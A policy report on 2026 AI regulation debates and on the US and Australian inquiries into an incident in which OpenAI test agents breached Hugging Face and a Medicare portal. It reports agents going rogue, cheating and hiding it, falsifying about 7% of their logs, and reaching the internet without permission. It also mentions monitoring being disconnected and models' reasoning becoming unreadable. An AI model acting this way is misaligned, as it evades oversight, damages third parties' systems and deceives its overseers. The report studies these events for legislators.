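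Republicans are split too. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called federal preemption a "non-starter". Senator Maria Cantwell also criticizes preemption, though she and Roy have little else in common politically.

Opponents of a federal ceiling on state AI laws can point out that three states have passed frontier safety laws while Congress has passed none. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called state legislators "a backstop for tech accountability" in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. A federal regulator with money, staff and a record of enforcement would weaken his argument. Supporters of a ceiling would have a stronger case if they showed that a developer could not obey two state laws at once, or that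 the cost of complying with several had delayed safe products. Counting state AI laws doesn't establish either, since many of them have nothing to do with frontier models.

On 4 December, AP reported that lawmakers still had not agreed whether federal rules should preempt state ones. Trahan's floor may win over Democrats like Cantwell, but it removes the main thing the bill offered industry and many Republicans.

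### The claim that restraint helps China

Speaker Mike Johnson has warned that the United States would lose its lead under a moratorium. His warning depends on the assumptions that American limits would slow American companies much more than Chinese ones, and that a Chinese lead would be worse than the dangers the limits prevent.

Houchin has used China to argue both for and against regulation. In June she warned against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws". In July, after the Hugging Face breach, she backed the Frontier Act. A press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office quoted her as saying of innovation and guardrails that "both are necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries". Her two statements are consistent if one federal rule costs companies less than many state rules.

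How much the United States can restrain AI development without falling behind China depends partly on the size of its lead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The estimate predates this year's strongest models from both countries, and benchmarks can miss differences in how well models do real work.

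A provisional emergency order under the Frontier Act, followed by one final order, would stop a model for at most 135 days, or about four and a half months, while other American developers could continue. The Sanders-Casar pause would stop all American developers until a new department had staff and rules, which could easily take longer than seven months. Fear of China is therefore a much better argument against a long pause by the United States alone than against audits or incident reports.

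Supporters of restraint reply that a system nobody can control would endanger both countries, whichever built it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told AP that the companies' pursuit of superintelligence was like "playing Russian roulette". The July incident gives this view some support, because the agents and the companies whose networks they entered were all American.

Restraint by one country removes only part of a shared danger. If Chinese developers are several months behind, they could reach the same dangerous capabilities soon after American companies stopped. Supporters of a long pause therefore need China to accept similar limits, or some way to slow Chinese developers.

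Evidence that Beijing was holding back its strongest models would undercut Johnson's argument if outsiders could verify it. If a Chinese model clearly overtook the best American ones, a pause by the United States alone would be much harder to defend, although an uncontrollable American model would be no safer.

### Chip controls in the defence bill

Training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips, and American companies such as Nvidia design the best ones. Limiting sales to China appeals both to members who want to win the race and those who want more time for safety. On 3 December Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved including three chip bills in the annual defence package. This was the last approval the bills needed from congressional negotiators, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on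 Nvidia, chip sales*.

- The AI OVERWATCH Act began as a plan to give Congress 30 days to block certain export licences, and a House committee approved it 42 to 2. A revised version would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, as well as remote access to them.
- The Chip Security Act would require security features in chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, describes these as tags that show which country a chip is in.
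- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of the equipment that makes chips and press allied countries' suppliers to do the same.

Johnson and the Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both supported adding chip restrictions. The bills won't become law unless the whole package does, but Congress has passed a defence authorisation every year for half a century.

The sharpest conflict over chips has been between congressional Republicans and a Republican White House. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. That year Nvidia, with White House backing, also lobbied successfully for Congress to drop a measure by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, that would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips. Banks confronted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about that lobbying at a Senate hearing on 3 December. Anger at Nvidia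 helped build support for the new bills, so members' votes will be an imprecise measure of their views on a race with China.

A former member of Congress argues against the bills in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and the American industry suffered. He fears the same for chips, and notes that the Chinese company Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

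Huawei's growth is a real warning, but export controls may not have caused it. Demand for AI chips has grown everywhere, and Beijing has its own reasons to favour domestic suppliers. A count of chips also doesn't measure how powerful they are. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Permission to sell was therefore not enough to win those customers back. The best test of the controls would compare the total computing power available to Chinese developers with what they could have had if they were free to buy American chips.

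Even if the controls work, they don't make American models safer. They could lengthen the American lead, which would let developers delay for safety with less risk of losing it, but none of the three bills requires developers to use the extra time for safety.

### Who should be able to stop a model

A cabinet secretary can act fastest. Under the Frontier Act, the commerce secretary's order would take effect as soon as the company received it, and a lawsuit would not automatically suspend it. A judge could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The AI Kill Switch Act gives a similar power to the homeland security secretary. The Sanders-Casar bill would create a new department, whose head the president would also choose.

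An independent agency, which Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed prefers, would usually have several members with fixed terms. It would probably act more slowly in an emergency because a majority would have to agree. Fixed terms also may not protect members from being fired. Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025, although the law allowed removal only for reasons such as neglect of duty.

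Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress that would let a court decide whether to halt a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the scale that the Frontier Act calls catastrophic. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

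A judge would protect a developer from a Commerce secretary with a political grudge. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that protection, since the Commerce Department temporarily blocked its models in June. But judges have no technical staff of their own, and they couldn't act unless Commerce asked. In a fast-moving incident, the government might also have too little evidence to convince a court.

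Private assessors would know the models best, but they would depend on the companies that pay them. Under the Frontier Act, an assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, but could not stop the model.

Trahan's November outline deals with part of the problem. Developers would choose their assessors at first, but Commerce would start assigning them once enough were licensed. If a company failed to fix a fault an assessor had found, Commerce could, after notice and a hearing, order it to act. Assessments would also apply to any developer of the most powerful models if it had spent $5 billion on AI over three years, half the July bill's spending threshold.

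Congress could combine these bodies by letting an assessor report a danger, a secretary stop the model for a few days and a judge decide whether the order should continue. This would allow a quick response and an early outside check, though the judge would still need technical help. How long the first order should last depends on whether officials are more likely to misuse the power or to act too late. A politically motivated order would strengthen the case for involving a judge sooner. If officials foresaw a disaster but lacked the power to stop it, there would be more reason to let them act faster.

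### Whether the answer depends on the president

Some members have held similar views under presidents of both parties. In September 2023, under Joe Biden, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed that an independent body license advanced AI. They still wanted federal oversight under Trump, though their 2025 bill gave testing to the Energy Department, whose head answers to the president. Trahan and Lieu would give emergency powers to Trump's cabinet even though House Democrats are investigating his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Banks and other Republicans want chip limits that reduce their own president's discretion.

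Trump's record is harder to interpret. He revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, then in June 2026 ordered a system for examining frontier models before release. Biden's order required some developers to share safety test results, while Trump's system is voluntary, so he may object to compulsion rather than have changed his principles once his own officials were in charge. He could also have acted because much more capable models had arrived.

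Party interest may matter more in the dispute over state law. Democrats will hold 30 governorships after the November elections, so a federal ceiling would restrict many states they run. That gives Republicans in Washington another reason to support it and Democrats another reason to oppose it. But party interest can't explain why Roy and Fiefia, both Republicans, oppose preemption under a Republican president, or why some Democrats supported the June draft.

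Congress could make the choice less partisan by delaying an emergency power until after the 2028 presidential election, because neither party knows who will hold it then. Members who distrust only Trump or Lutnick should find such a law easier to accept, and those who still objected would more likely be worried about the power itself. The delay has a serious drawback, however, because the government would have to wait about two years for authority it might need sooner.

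## How Congress investigates an AI incident: the OpenAI inquiries

Congress can question a company about an accident without a new AI law. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, members of Congress sent OpenAI at least six requests for information or access between 31 July and 10 September 2026. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. All of this depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Congressional committees can force a company to hand over records, but none appears to have used that power against OpenAI by early December.

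### The power and its limits

The Constitution doesn't mention congressional investigations, but the Supreme Court treats them as part of the power to legislate because Congress needs to understand a subject to write sensible laws about it.

*McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) arose from a Senate inquiry into why Attorney General Harry Daugherty had not prosecuted government corruption. His brother Mally, an Ohio banker, ignored subpoenas, which are legally enforceable orders to testify or produce documents, and the Senate ordered his arrest. The Supreme Court sided with the Senate and called the power of inquiry "an essential and appropriate auxiliary to the legislative function". The Senate didn't need a particular bill in mind, as long as Congress could legislate on the subject.

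*Watkins v. United States* (1957) limited Congress's power to investigate. John Watkins, a labour organiser, told the House Committee on Un-American Activities about his own past but refused to name people he believed had left the Communist Party. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction for contempt because the committee had never made clear how its questions related to the subject of its inquiry. The Court held that Congress has no power "to expose for the sake of exposure" and is neither a police force nor a court.

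In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), House committees had subpoenaed President Trump's financial records from his accountants and banks. The Supreme Court created a stricter test for subpoenas seeking a president's personal papers, because they involve a conflict between two branches of government. A subpoena for a private company's records is still subject to the ordinary rule that it must serve a valid legislative purpose.

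OpenAI would struggle to argue that questions about its agents fail this test, because bills on testing, incident reporting and liability are already before Congress. It could more easily resist a demand meant only to prove that a particular engineer had committed a crime, though a proper inquiry remains proper if it happens to uncover a crime.

The company could raise a few narrower objections. An employee could invoke the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination, but a corporation has no such right. Trade secrecy isn't grounds for refusing a congressional subpoena, though a committee can agree to keep the secrets private. Committees have long claimed that they can decide whether to honor attorney-client privilege, but *Mazars* suggests that witnesses keep that protection.

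### Who can compel an answer

Subpoena rules differ between the chambers and between committees, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* explains. A committee can investigate only subjects that its chamber has assigned to it. AI is not an obvious subject for Senator Josh Hawley's subcommittee on disaster management, which may be why he called his hearing "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". The subcommittee's parent, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, has a broad remit.

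Most House committees let the chair issue a subpoena alone. In many Senate committees, the chair needs the agreement of the senior minority member or a majority vote. Under such a rule, Hawley would need the agreement of Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat. Kim has called for faster action on AI and might well agree. Rand Paul, who chairs the full committee, could be harder to persuade, since he blocked a kill-switch bill in September.

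Members of the minority can write to a company, publicise its silence and press the chair to act, but they can't compel an answer. A federal statute lets any seven members of the House Oversight Committee request information from government agencies, but not from private companies, so Representative Greg Casar, who sits on that committee, could not force OpenAI to answer him. Hawley's letter had no legal force by itself either, but he could threaten to follow it with a subpoena.

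OpenAI could legally ignore either letter, but lying in a reply could be a crime. Federal law prohibits knowingly false statements in an investigation under a committee's authority. That would probably cover a reply to Hawley, but it may not cover a reply to Casar and his colleagues, who wrote on their own.

Congress has three ways to enforce a subpoena:

- In criminal contempt, the full House or Senate refers the witness for prosecution. The penalty is a fine and up to a year in prison, but the Justice Department decides in practice whether to bring the case.
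- In civil enforcement, the chamber asks a court to order compliance. A witness who still refuses is in contempt of court.
- In inherent contempt, the chamber has its own officers arrest and detain the witness, as in the *McGrain* case. Neither chamber has done this since the 1930s.

Civil enforcement is the most realistic route against a company, especially while a president who calls the danger a hoax controls the Justice Department, but it is slow. In October 2015, another subcommittee of the same Senate committee as Hawley's subpoenaed the chief executive of Backpage, a classified advertising site, in an inquiry into sex trafficking. The Senate voted 96 to 0 in March 2016 to enforce the subpoena, and in August, about ten months after it was issued, a court ordered him to comply.

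A dispute of that length would outlast the current Congress, which ends on 3 January. House subpoenas lapse with the Congress that issued them, so a new committee would have to start again. Hawley will also lose his chairmanship when Democrats take control of the Senate.

### The letters to OpenAI

| Date in 2026 | From | Main request | Deadline | Known response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | Andy Ogles (Republican) and Delia Ramirez (Democrat) | A briefing for their House subcommittee | None | None public |
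| 10 August | Casar and 28 other House Democrats | Public release of the incident logs, and answers to 23 questions | 24 August | Reply on 31 August, without the logs |
| 2 September | Casar | The missing answers | 15 September | None public |
| 9 September | Hawley | Answers to 16 questions, and many documents | 1 October | General statement to the press |
| 9 September | Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Answers to seven questions | 24 September | None public |
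| 10 September | Chris Van Hollen (Democrat) | Information for federal cybersecurity agencies | Immediate | General statement to the press |

Ogles and Ramirez lead the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and theirs was the only one of these letters signed by members of both parties. They were concerned that OpenAI had failed to detect its agents' activity in real time (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They also noted that the guardrails that stop criminals from misusing an AI model can stop a victim from using it to investigate an attack, a difficulty that most of the debate has ignored. Because they asked only for a briefing, OpenAI could have satisfied their request without leaving a public record.

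Casar's first letter (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) was far more detailed. He and his colleagues wanted OpenAI to publish its logs of what the agents did. They asked whether anyone had warned the company of the risk, how often its internal agents had exceeded their authority in the past year, and whether any model had left notes to help later models escape control. Their last question was about what OpenAI still did not know.

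OpenAI missed the lawmakers' deadline by a week. It told Casar and Representative Doris Matsui that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). For the facts of the incident, it referred them to already public material, including its own report, a presentation at a security conference and the outside review by METR and Redwood Research.

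Accounts differ on whether OpenAI gave Congress any of the logs. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI eventually provided some on 31 August. But Casar (2026) wrote to OpenAI two days later, "You have failed to release the logs like the letter asked." The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) also reported that the company had declined to hand them over. Casar's account is more reliable because he received OpenAI's reply.

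OpenAI may have had a good reason not to publish the logs. Attackers could learn useful methods from them, and publication could expose data that belongs to Hugging Face and its users. Those risks would justify keeping the logs from the public but not from Congress, because a committee can examine sensitive records in private. Casar had asked OpenAI to publish the logs, so we can't infer from its refusal how it would respond to a committee's confidential request.

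Casar listed nine groups of unanswered questions. OpenAI had not told him how many times its models had reached the internet without permission, or whether, as Reuters had reported, monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests. He still didn't know what danger level OpenAI had assigned to the models under its own safety rules, whether it had informed law enforcement, or what had happened to the data the agents took.

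Casar had also written to Anthropic about its security lapses, and was dissatisfied with that reply too. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), his office complained that Anthropic failed to answer most of the questions fully. Casar and 18 other Democrats also asked Speaker Mike Johnson to hold open hearings at which AI chief executives would testify under oath, Common Dreams reported. The Democrats could not call such hearings themselves because Republicans controlled the House committees.

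Blumenthal focused on how far OpenAI had cooperated with outsiders. According to Blumenthal (2026), researchers had found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had made nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website. He asked how the company had missed the posts and which other sites its agents had used. He also asked whether OpenAI had withheld anything from the outside reviewers, when its board's safety committee had learned of the breaches, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's advice.

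Blumenthal is the senior Democrat on the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which issued the Backpage subpoena. He chaired it the last time Democrats held the Senate. If he chairs it again in January, he could use a subpoena to seek answers to the same questions.

Van Hollen, from Maryland, wanted OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess the risks of its models, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. This would have been a small, voluntary version of the government testing that some bills would require. It may also have been more practical than a demand for logs, because the agencies employ people who can interpret such material.

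### Hawley's 16 questions

Hawley opened the only formal investigation among these inquiries. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) describes a six-page letter in which he asks questions and requests a long list of documents. Mother Jones adds that he asked about incidents going back to OpenAI's founding. His requests fall into six groups.

| Subject | What Hawley wanted | Use to a legislator |
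|---|---|---|
| What happened | A description of the test environment, the models involved and a timestamped timeline | Deciding what containment rules might have prevented it |
| Who knew, and when | The reasons for continuing the tests after early signs of trouble, and internal communications | Deciding when a duty to report or stop should begin |
| Earlier incidents | Every case in which agents compromised a test environment or an outside system | Learning whether July was exceptional |
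| Safeguards | Policies, training materials, source code, monitoring records and steps to protect personal data | Finding precautions that a law could require |
| Outside review | The reviewers' agreements with OpenAI and the reasons for limits on their access | Writing rules for independent audits |
| Liability | Who is responsible when an agent causes harm | Drafting a liability bill |

The questions about what OpenAI knew matter most to Hawley's accusation. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he called the company "reckless" for not taking more drastic action after its researchers learned that the agents had gone rogue. Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the company's account, in which the first entry on an unauthorised message board appeared on 12 May. Cybersecurity tests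 resumed in July after staff had rebuilt the affected service, and the agents soon set up the board again. Casar's second letter adds that OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that the tests continued both times.

These dates show that OpenAI had warnings and continued, but not that anyone in charge understood the warnings and decided to take the risk, which is roughly what recklessness means in law. If, as OpenAI maintains, its staff did not understand the implications of what they saw in May, the failure looks more like negligence, and a law that punished only conscious risk-taking would not cover it. The internal messages from May to July are therefore the most valuable items on Hawley's list, because they may show who understood the warnings.

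The liability question calls for Sam Altman's opinion rather than evidence, and it is up to Congress to decide who should pay for damage caused by a rogue agent. Hawley might learn more by asking whether OpenAI had compensated Hugging Face and whether its insurance covered the attack.

Hawley made a broad request, and OpenAI could fairly object to handing over source code that had little to do with the incident. Committees usually settle such objections by narrowing the request or reading sensitive material in private. Without a subpoena, though, the company has less reason to negotiate. OpenAI publicly told Kapko that it had conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report, the same report Hawley had criticized for its omissions.

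### The hearing of 30 September

Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Hawley said he had invited Altman to testify and that Altman had declined. The subcommittee instead heard from five outsiders. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs' *Rogue AI* (2026) page lists four of them. The fifth was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts the future of AI.

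Chris Painter, the president of METR, knew most about the incident because his organisation had helped review it. He told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test, far more than the 1,200 or so that joined the message board. The agents found ways to cheat and then spent days trying to hide it, and he called the attack on Hugging Face "just an offshoot" of that larger effort. According to Krishnan, Painter also warned that agents now work too fast for people to supervise in detail, so companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems. He wanted companies and the government to publish more about what models can do, how well safeguards work and what goes wrong. In his written evidence, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), Painter stressed that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed.

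Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people. He recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development, closer monitoring and an effort to keep models' reasoning readable. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how soon AI systems would communicate in a form people couldn't interpret. Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason partly in language they couldn't fully understand, and he knew of no reliable technical solution.

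In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) estimated a roughly 50% chance that AI systems would automate the whole AI research process by the end of 2028. People would then be like the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs and would depend on the AIs' own explanations of their work. This is one forecaster's guess, and the July incident supports it only indirectly.

The other two witnesses spoke about law and infrastructure. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, thought existing law might cover the incident but expected many confusing court decisions. He urged strict liability when an agent causes injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, described an AI-assisted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, that failed because the utility had replaced its default passwords. Many small American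 utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks, he said, so Congress could reduce the danger from rogue agents without regulating AI developers.

The senators spent part of the hearing on China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, argued that China would not pause if the United States did, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said the United States was caught "between a rock and a hard place". Gallego doubted that a government that tightly controls its internet would let rogue agents run loose in its economy. None of the five witnesses testified as an expert on Chinese policy, so the hearing did little to settle the question.

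The hearing gave senators several proposals and a clear account of what the agents had done. Senators learned much less about why OpenAI had let the tests continue, because nobody who had made that decision attended. Hawley had also set OpenAI's deadline for answers for the day after the hearing, so the subcommittee could not use the company's replies to question witnesses. According to Krishnan, the hearing ended without agreement on next steps.

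Five days later, OpenAI did send a senior representative to testify under oath before the New York City Council. dpa-AFX's *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta also sent people. SpaceXAI, the company behind the Grok models, did not attend, although the council had subpoenaed it. OpenAI was willing to answer questions under oath in October, so Hawley might have had more success if he had asked for a senior safety official instead of the chief executive, or had issued a subpoena.

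Neither Hawley nor OpenAI appears to have published answers to the 16 questions since the deadline passed, and his subcommittee is not known to have issued a subpoena or a report. OpenAI may have replied in private, since committees often keep a company's answers confidential while they investigate. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, predicted that OpenAI probably wouldn't comply and called the inquiry "a mild concession" to opposition to the industry. The public record so far gives little reason to disagree, but the Backpage inquiry took more than a year from the first subpoena to the final report.

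### The evidence Congress has

Most of what Congress knows about the incident comes from OpenAI or from reviewers to whom OpenAI gave access. OpenAI concedes in its report that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the report omits the instructions the researchers gave the agents. Those instructions could help investigators determine whether the agents ignored a clear limit or never received one.

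The review by METR and Redwood Research is the best outside evidence. Its three investigators took no payment from OpenAI and saw about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the models' written reasoning. They had planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, apart from what they disclose.

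The terms of the review still left large gaps:

- The dates in scope were 26 June to 13 July, and most of the records came from the last week of that period. That left out the early signs in May and the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.
- The investigators did not examine how OpenAI had conducted its own investigation.
- They could not put questions to the unreleased model that, according to Hawley's letter, was involved in 95% of the attack activity.
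- They used AI to help analyse the records and could not rule out errors in that analysis.

The review is therefore strong evidence of how the agents behaved during one important period, but weak evidence of what OpenAI's managers knew. Hawley relied on it when he wrote that the company had known of rogue behaviour and let the tests continue. OpenAI's own account of May and June would have supported that claim better.

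METR also has a possible conflict of interest, even without payment, because it depends on AI companies for access to their unreleased models and could lose that access if it published a harsh report. Nothing in its work on this incident suggests that it held back. But if Congress comes to rely on reviews like this one, the companies will choose who investigates them and on what terms.

The logs that Casar wants would not settle every question either. MeriTalk reports that about 7% of the records METR evaluated contained false entries, in which an agent had made it look as if it had run different commands. METR considered the falsification small in scale, but an investigator would still need to compare those records with others that the agents couldn't alter, such as Hugging Face's. Hugging Face published a technical report in July with code and evidence from its systems, which makes it an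 important check on OpenAI's version.

This kind of evidence may become harder to get. The reviewers could reconstruct the agents' motives because the models wrote out their reasoning in readable text. OpenAI has described its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, as "less monitorable", and Blumenthal cites safety researchers who fear that technical changes in it would make a similar investigation harder. Even if Congress subpoenaed every record after a future incident, it might not be able to tell what the agents had been trying to do.

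Congress can rely less on OpenAI now. A committee could take sworn testimony from the staff who saw the early warnings, protect employees who come forward, and collect records from Hugging Face and the other services the agents entered. It would also need technical experts to analyse tens of thousands of messages, and few such experts are independent of the AI companies.

### State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission

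State officials began writing to OpenAI at about the same time as Congress. A joint letter from several state attorneys general, dated 4 August, is on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), led by Brenna Bird, a Republican. California's attorney general has since issued a subpoena. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, is investigating several AI developers, including OpenAI. Unlike a committee of Congress, which considers whether the law should change, these officials want to know whether a company broke existing law.

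| Investigator | Purpose | How it compels evidence | What it can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee of Congress | To inform legislation and oversee existing law | Subpoena, with enforcement by the full chamber or a court | Publish a report, hold hearings, propose a bill |
| California's attorney general | To enforce state law | Subpoena, with enforcement by a state court | Sue for penalties or a court order |
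| FTC | To stop unfair or deceptive business practices | Civil investigative demand, similar to a subpoena, with enforcement by a federal court | Settle with the company or take legal action against it |

California's attorney general is unusually well placed to investigate OpenAI. He can enforce the state's frontier AI law, and he negotiated safety commitments with the company when it restructured in 2025. He can also begin a case without a legislative vote, whereas Hawley would need a Senate majority to take OpenAI to court.

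The FTC's main question would be narrower than Hawley's. The agency could examine whether OpenAI had misled customers about its safety practices or harmed people in ways they couldn't reasonably avoid. It has less reason to ask how Congress should define loss of control or who should license auditors. Its leaders also answer in practice to the president, whose administration prefers voluntary commitments.

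Confidentiality is the greatest practical difference. The FTC and California's attorney general must generally keep what they collect private unless they bring a case. Members of Congress can reveal almost anything at a hearing, because the Constitution protects them from lawsuits over their legislative work. A company may therefore be more candid with an agency, but the public and other legislators could wait years to learn what it said. Federal law does allow the FTC to share its files with a congressional committee, as long as it notifies the company.

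Parallel cases also give OpenAI a reason to say little to Congress. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued the company on 29 September, two days before Hawley's deadline. According to Liu, the group wants a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers, and OpenAI says the suit has no merit. Anything OpenAI told Hawley about who knew of the agents' behaviour could help the plaintiffs in that case, or a state attorney general in a later one, so its lawyers would have advised caution even if it had nothing to hide.

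## Parties and inquiries in Australia, the United Kingdom and the European Union

In Australia, unlike in the United States, the government and the main opposition agree on much of the remedy for advanced AI risk. In the United Kingdom, the clearest divide is between ministers, who have delayed a law on frontier models, and members of several parties who want one. The European Union already has such a law, so the European Commission can investigate a developer without waiting for politicians to agree.

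In Australia and the United Kingdom, unlike in the United States, whoever controls the lower house forms the government. Ministers therefore write most bills and can usually pass them in that house, and no president can veto them. But Australia's Labor government has no majority in the Senate, so it needs votes from other parties to pass bills.

### The Medicare portal incident

On 18 June 2026, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI was evaluating the model, which was searching for answers to its task. OpenAI says the model did not access any personal health records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach unacceptable but said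 its direct consequences were minor.

OpenAI found the breach in August, when it reviewed its training after the Hugging Face attack. It told Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September by emailing a generic inbox that staff checked only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met Sam Altman about a week earlier. The government may have been slow too. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) cites emails and texts that show delays in Canberra. Albanese made the breach public in late September.

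Australia learned of the breach 84 days after it happened. OpenAI did not know about it either for much of that time, so a reporting deadline would have shortened only the wait between discovery and the email. Under new Australian laws, companies must disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). A similar rule for AI developers, counted from discovery, would have brought the news in August or at the very start of September. To learn of it in June, Australia would have needed better monitoring by OpenAI or Services Australia.

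Nobody has settled whether OpenAI broke Australian law. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a summary by the aggregator HeadTopics, asserts that the agent did not break any. It also reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of a case therefore does not show that the conduct was legal. Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, told TimesLIVE, "We would prosecute humans who did such hacking."

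### The Australian committee and its hearing

Parliament had set up its inquiry before the public knew of the breach. On 20 August both houses created a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary committee with members from each. The idea came from the Coalition, the conservative alliance of the Liberal and National parties, and the Labor government backed it. Three Coalition spokesmen, Hastie, Duniam and Violi, wrote in their *Joint Statement* (2026) that AI posed "moral, strategic and economic challenges" and that Parliament had a responsibility to develop a national response.

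According to *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026), the terms of reference covered 13 areas, including national security, productivity, living standards, copyright, control over Australian data and the adequacy of existing laws. Public submissions were due by 14 September and the committee's report by 30 November. A petition on the campaign site GetUp described 16 working days as too short for a genuine inquiry and expressed suspicion that the two major parties had already decided the findings.

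The committee had 12 members from Labor, the Coalition and the crossbench. Labor's Jo Briskey was the chair and Liberal senator Jonno Duniam was her deputy. According to GetUp's petition, Kate Chaney was the only independent. The Greens had no seat. According to the Parliament of Australia, they had held the deputy chair of an earlier Senate inquiry into AI, which reported in 2024.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew from the United States to appear in Sydney on 6 October. Altman had declined to appear, as he had declined Senator Hawley's invitation a week earlier, when OpenAI sent no one in his place. Kwon apologised and said the company had delayed speaking to the people affected because it wanted more facts, but now thought it better "to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also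 agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

Members learned several things that outsiders had little other way of knowing:

- OpenAI's agents had entered at least five federal and state government websites in Australia, and the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents.
- It was checking about 50 petabytes of records for further incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The review went back to November 2025.
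- It now monitored models in training in real time, with an alarm for unauthorised contact with the internet. Kwon credited this with a warning to the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

These are the company's own claims, and the committee had no independent evidence to test them against. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, testified that his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar Australian cases, which is reassuring only if the search would have detected such a case.

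OpenAI had commercial reasons to cooperate. It is involved in a very large data centre near Sydney, and TimesLIVE reported that data centre projects linked to OpenAI and Anthropic were still waiting for government clearance. An Australian committee can order a witness in the country to attend but has no practical way to compel an American executive in California, so the risk of being refused clearance may have influenced OpenAI more than a summons could.

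### What the Australian parties want

On 12 October Briskey and Duniam sent the prime minister jointly signed early recommendations. According to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, which relays an ABC News report, they wanted independent safety audits by experts with access to the companies' systems, and prompt incident reports with clear deadlines. Companies that trained frontier models in Australia would also have to give the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, early access to the models. US senators had failed to agree on who should run such checks.

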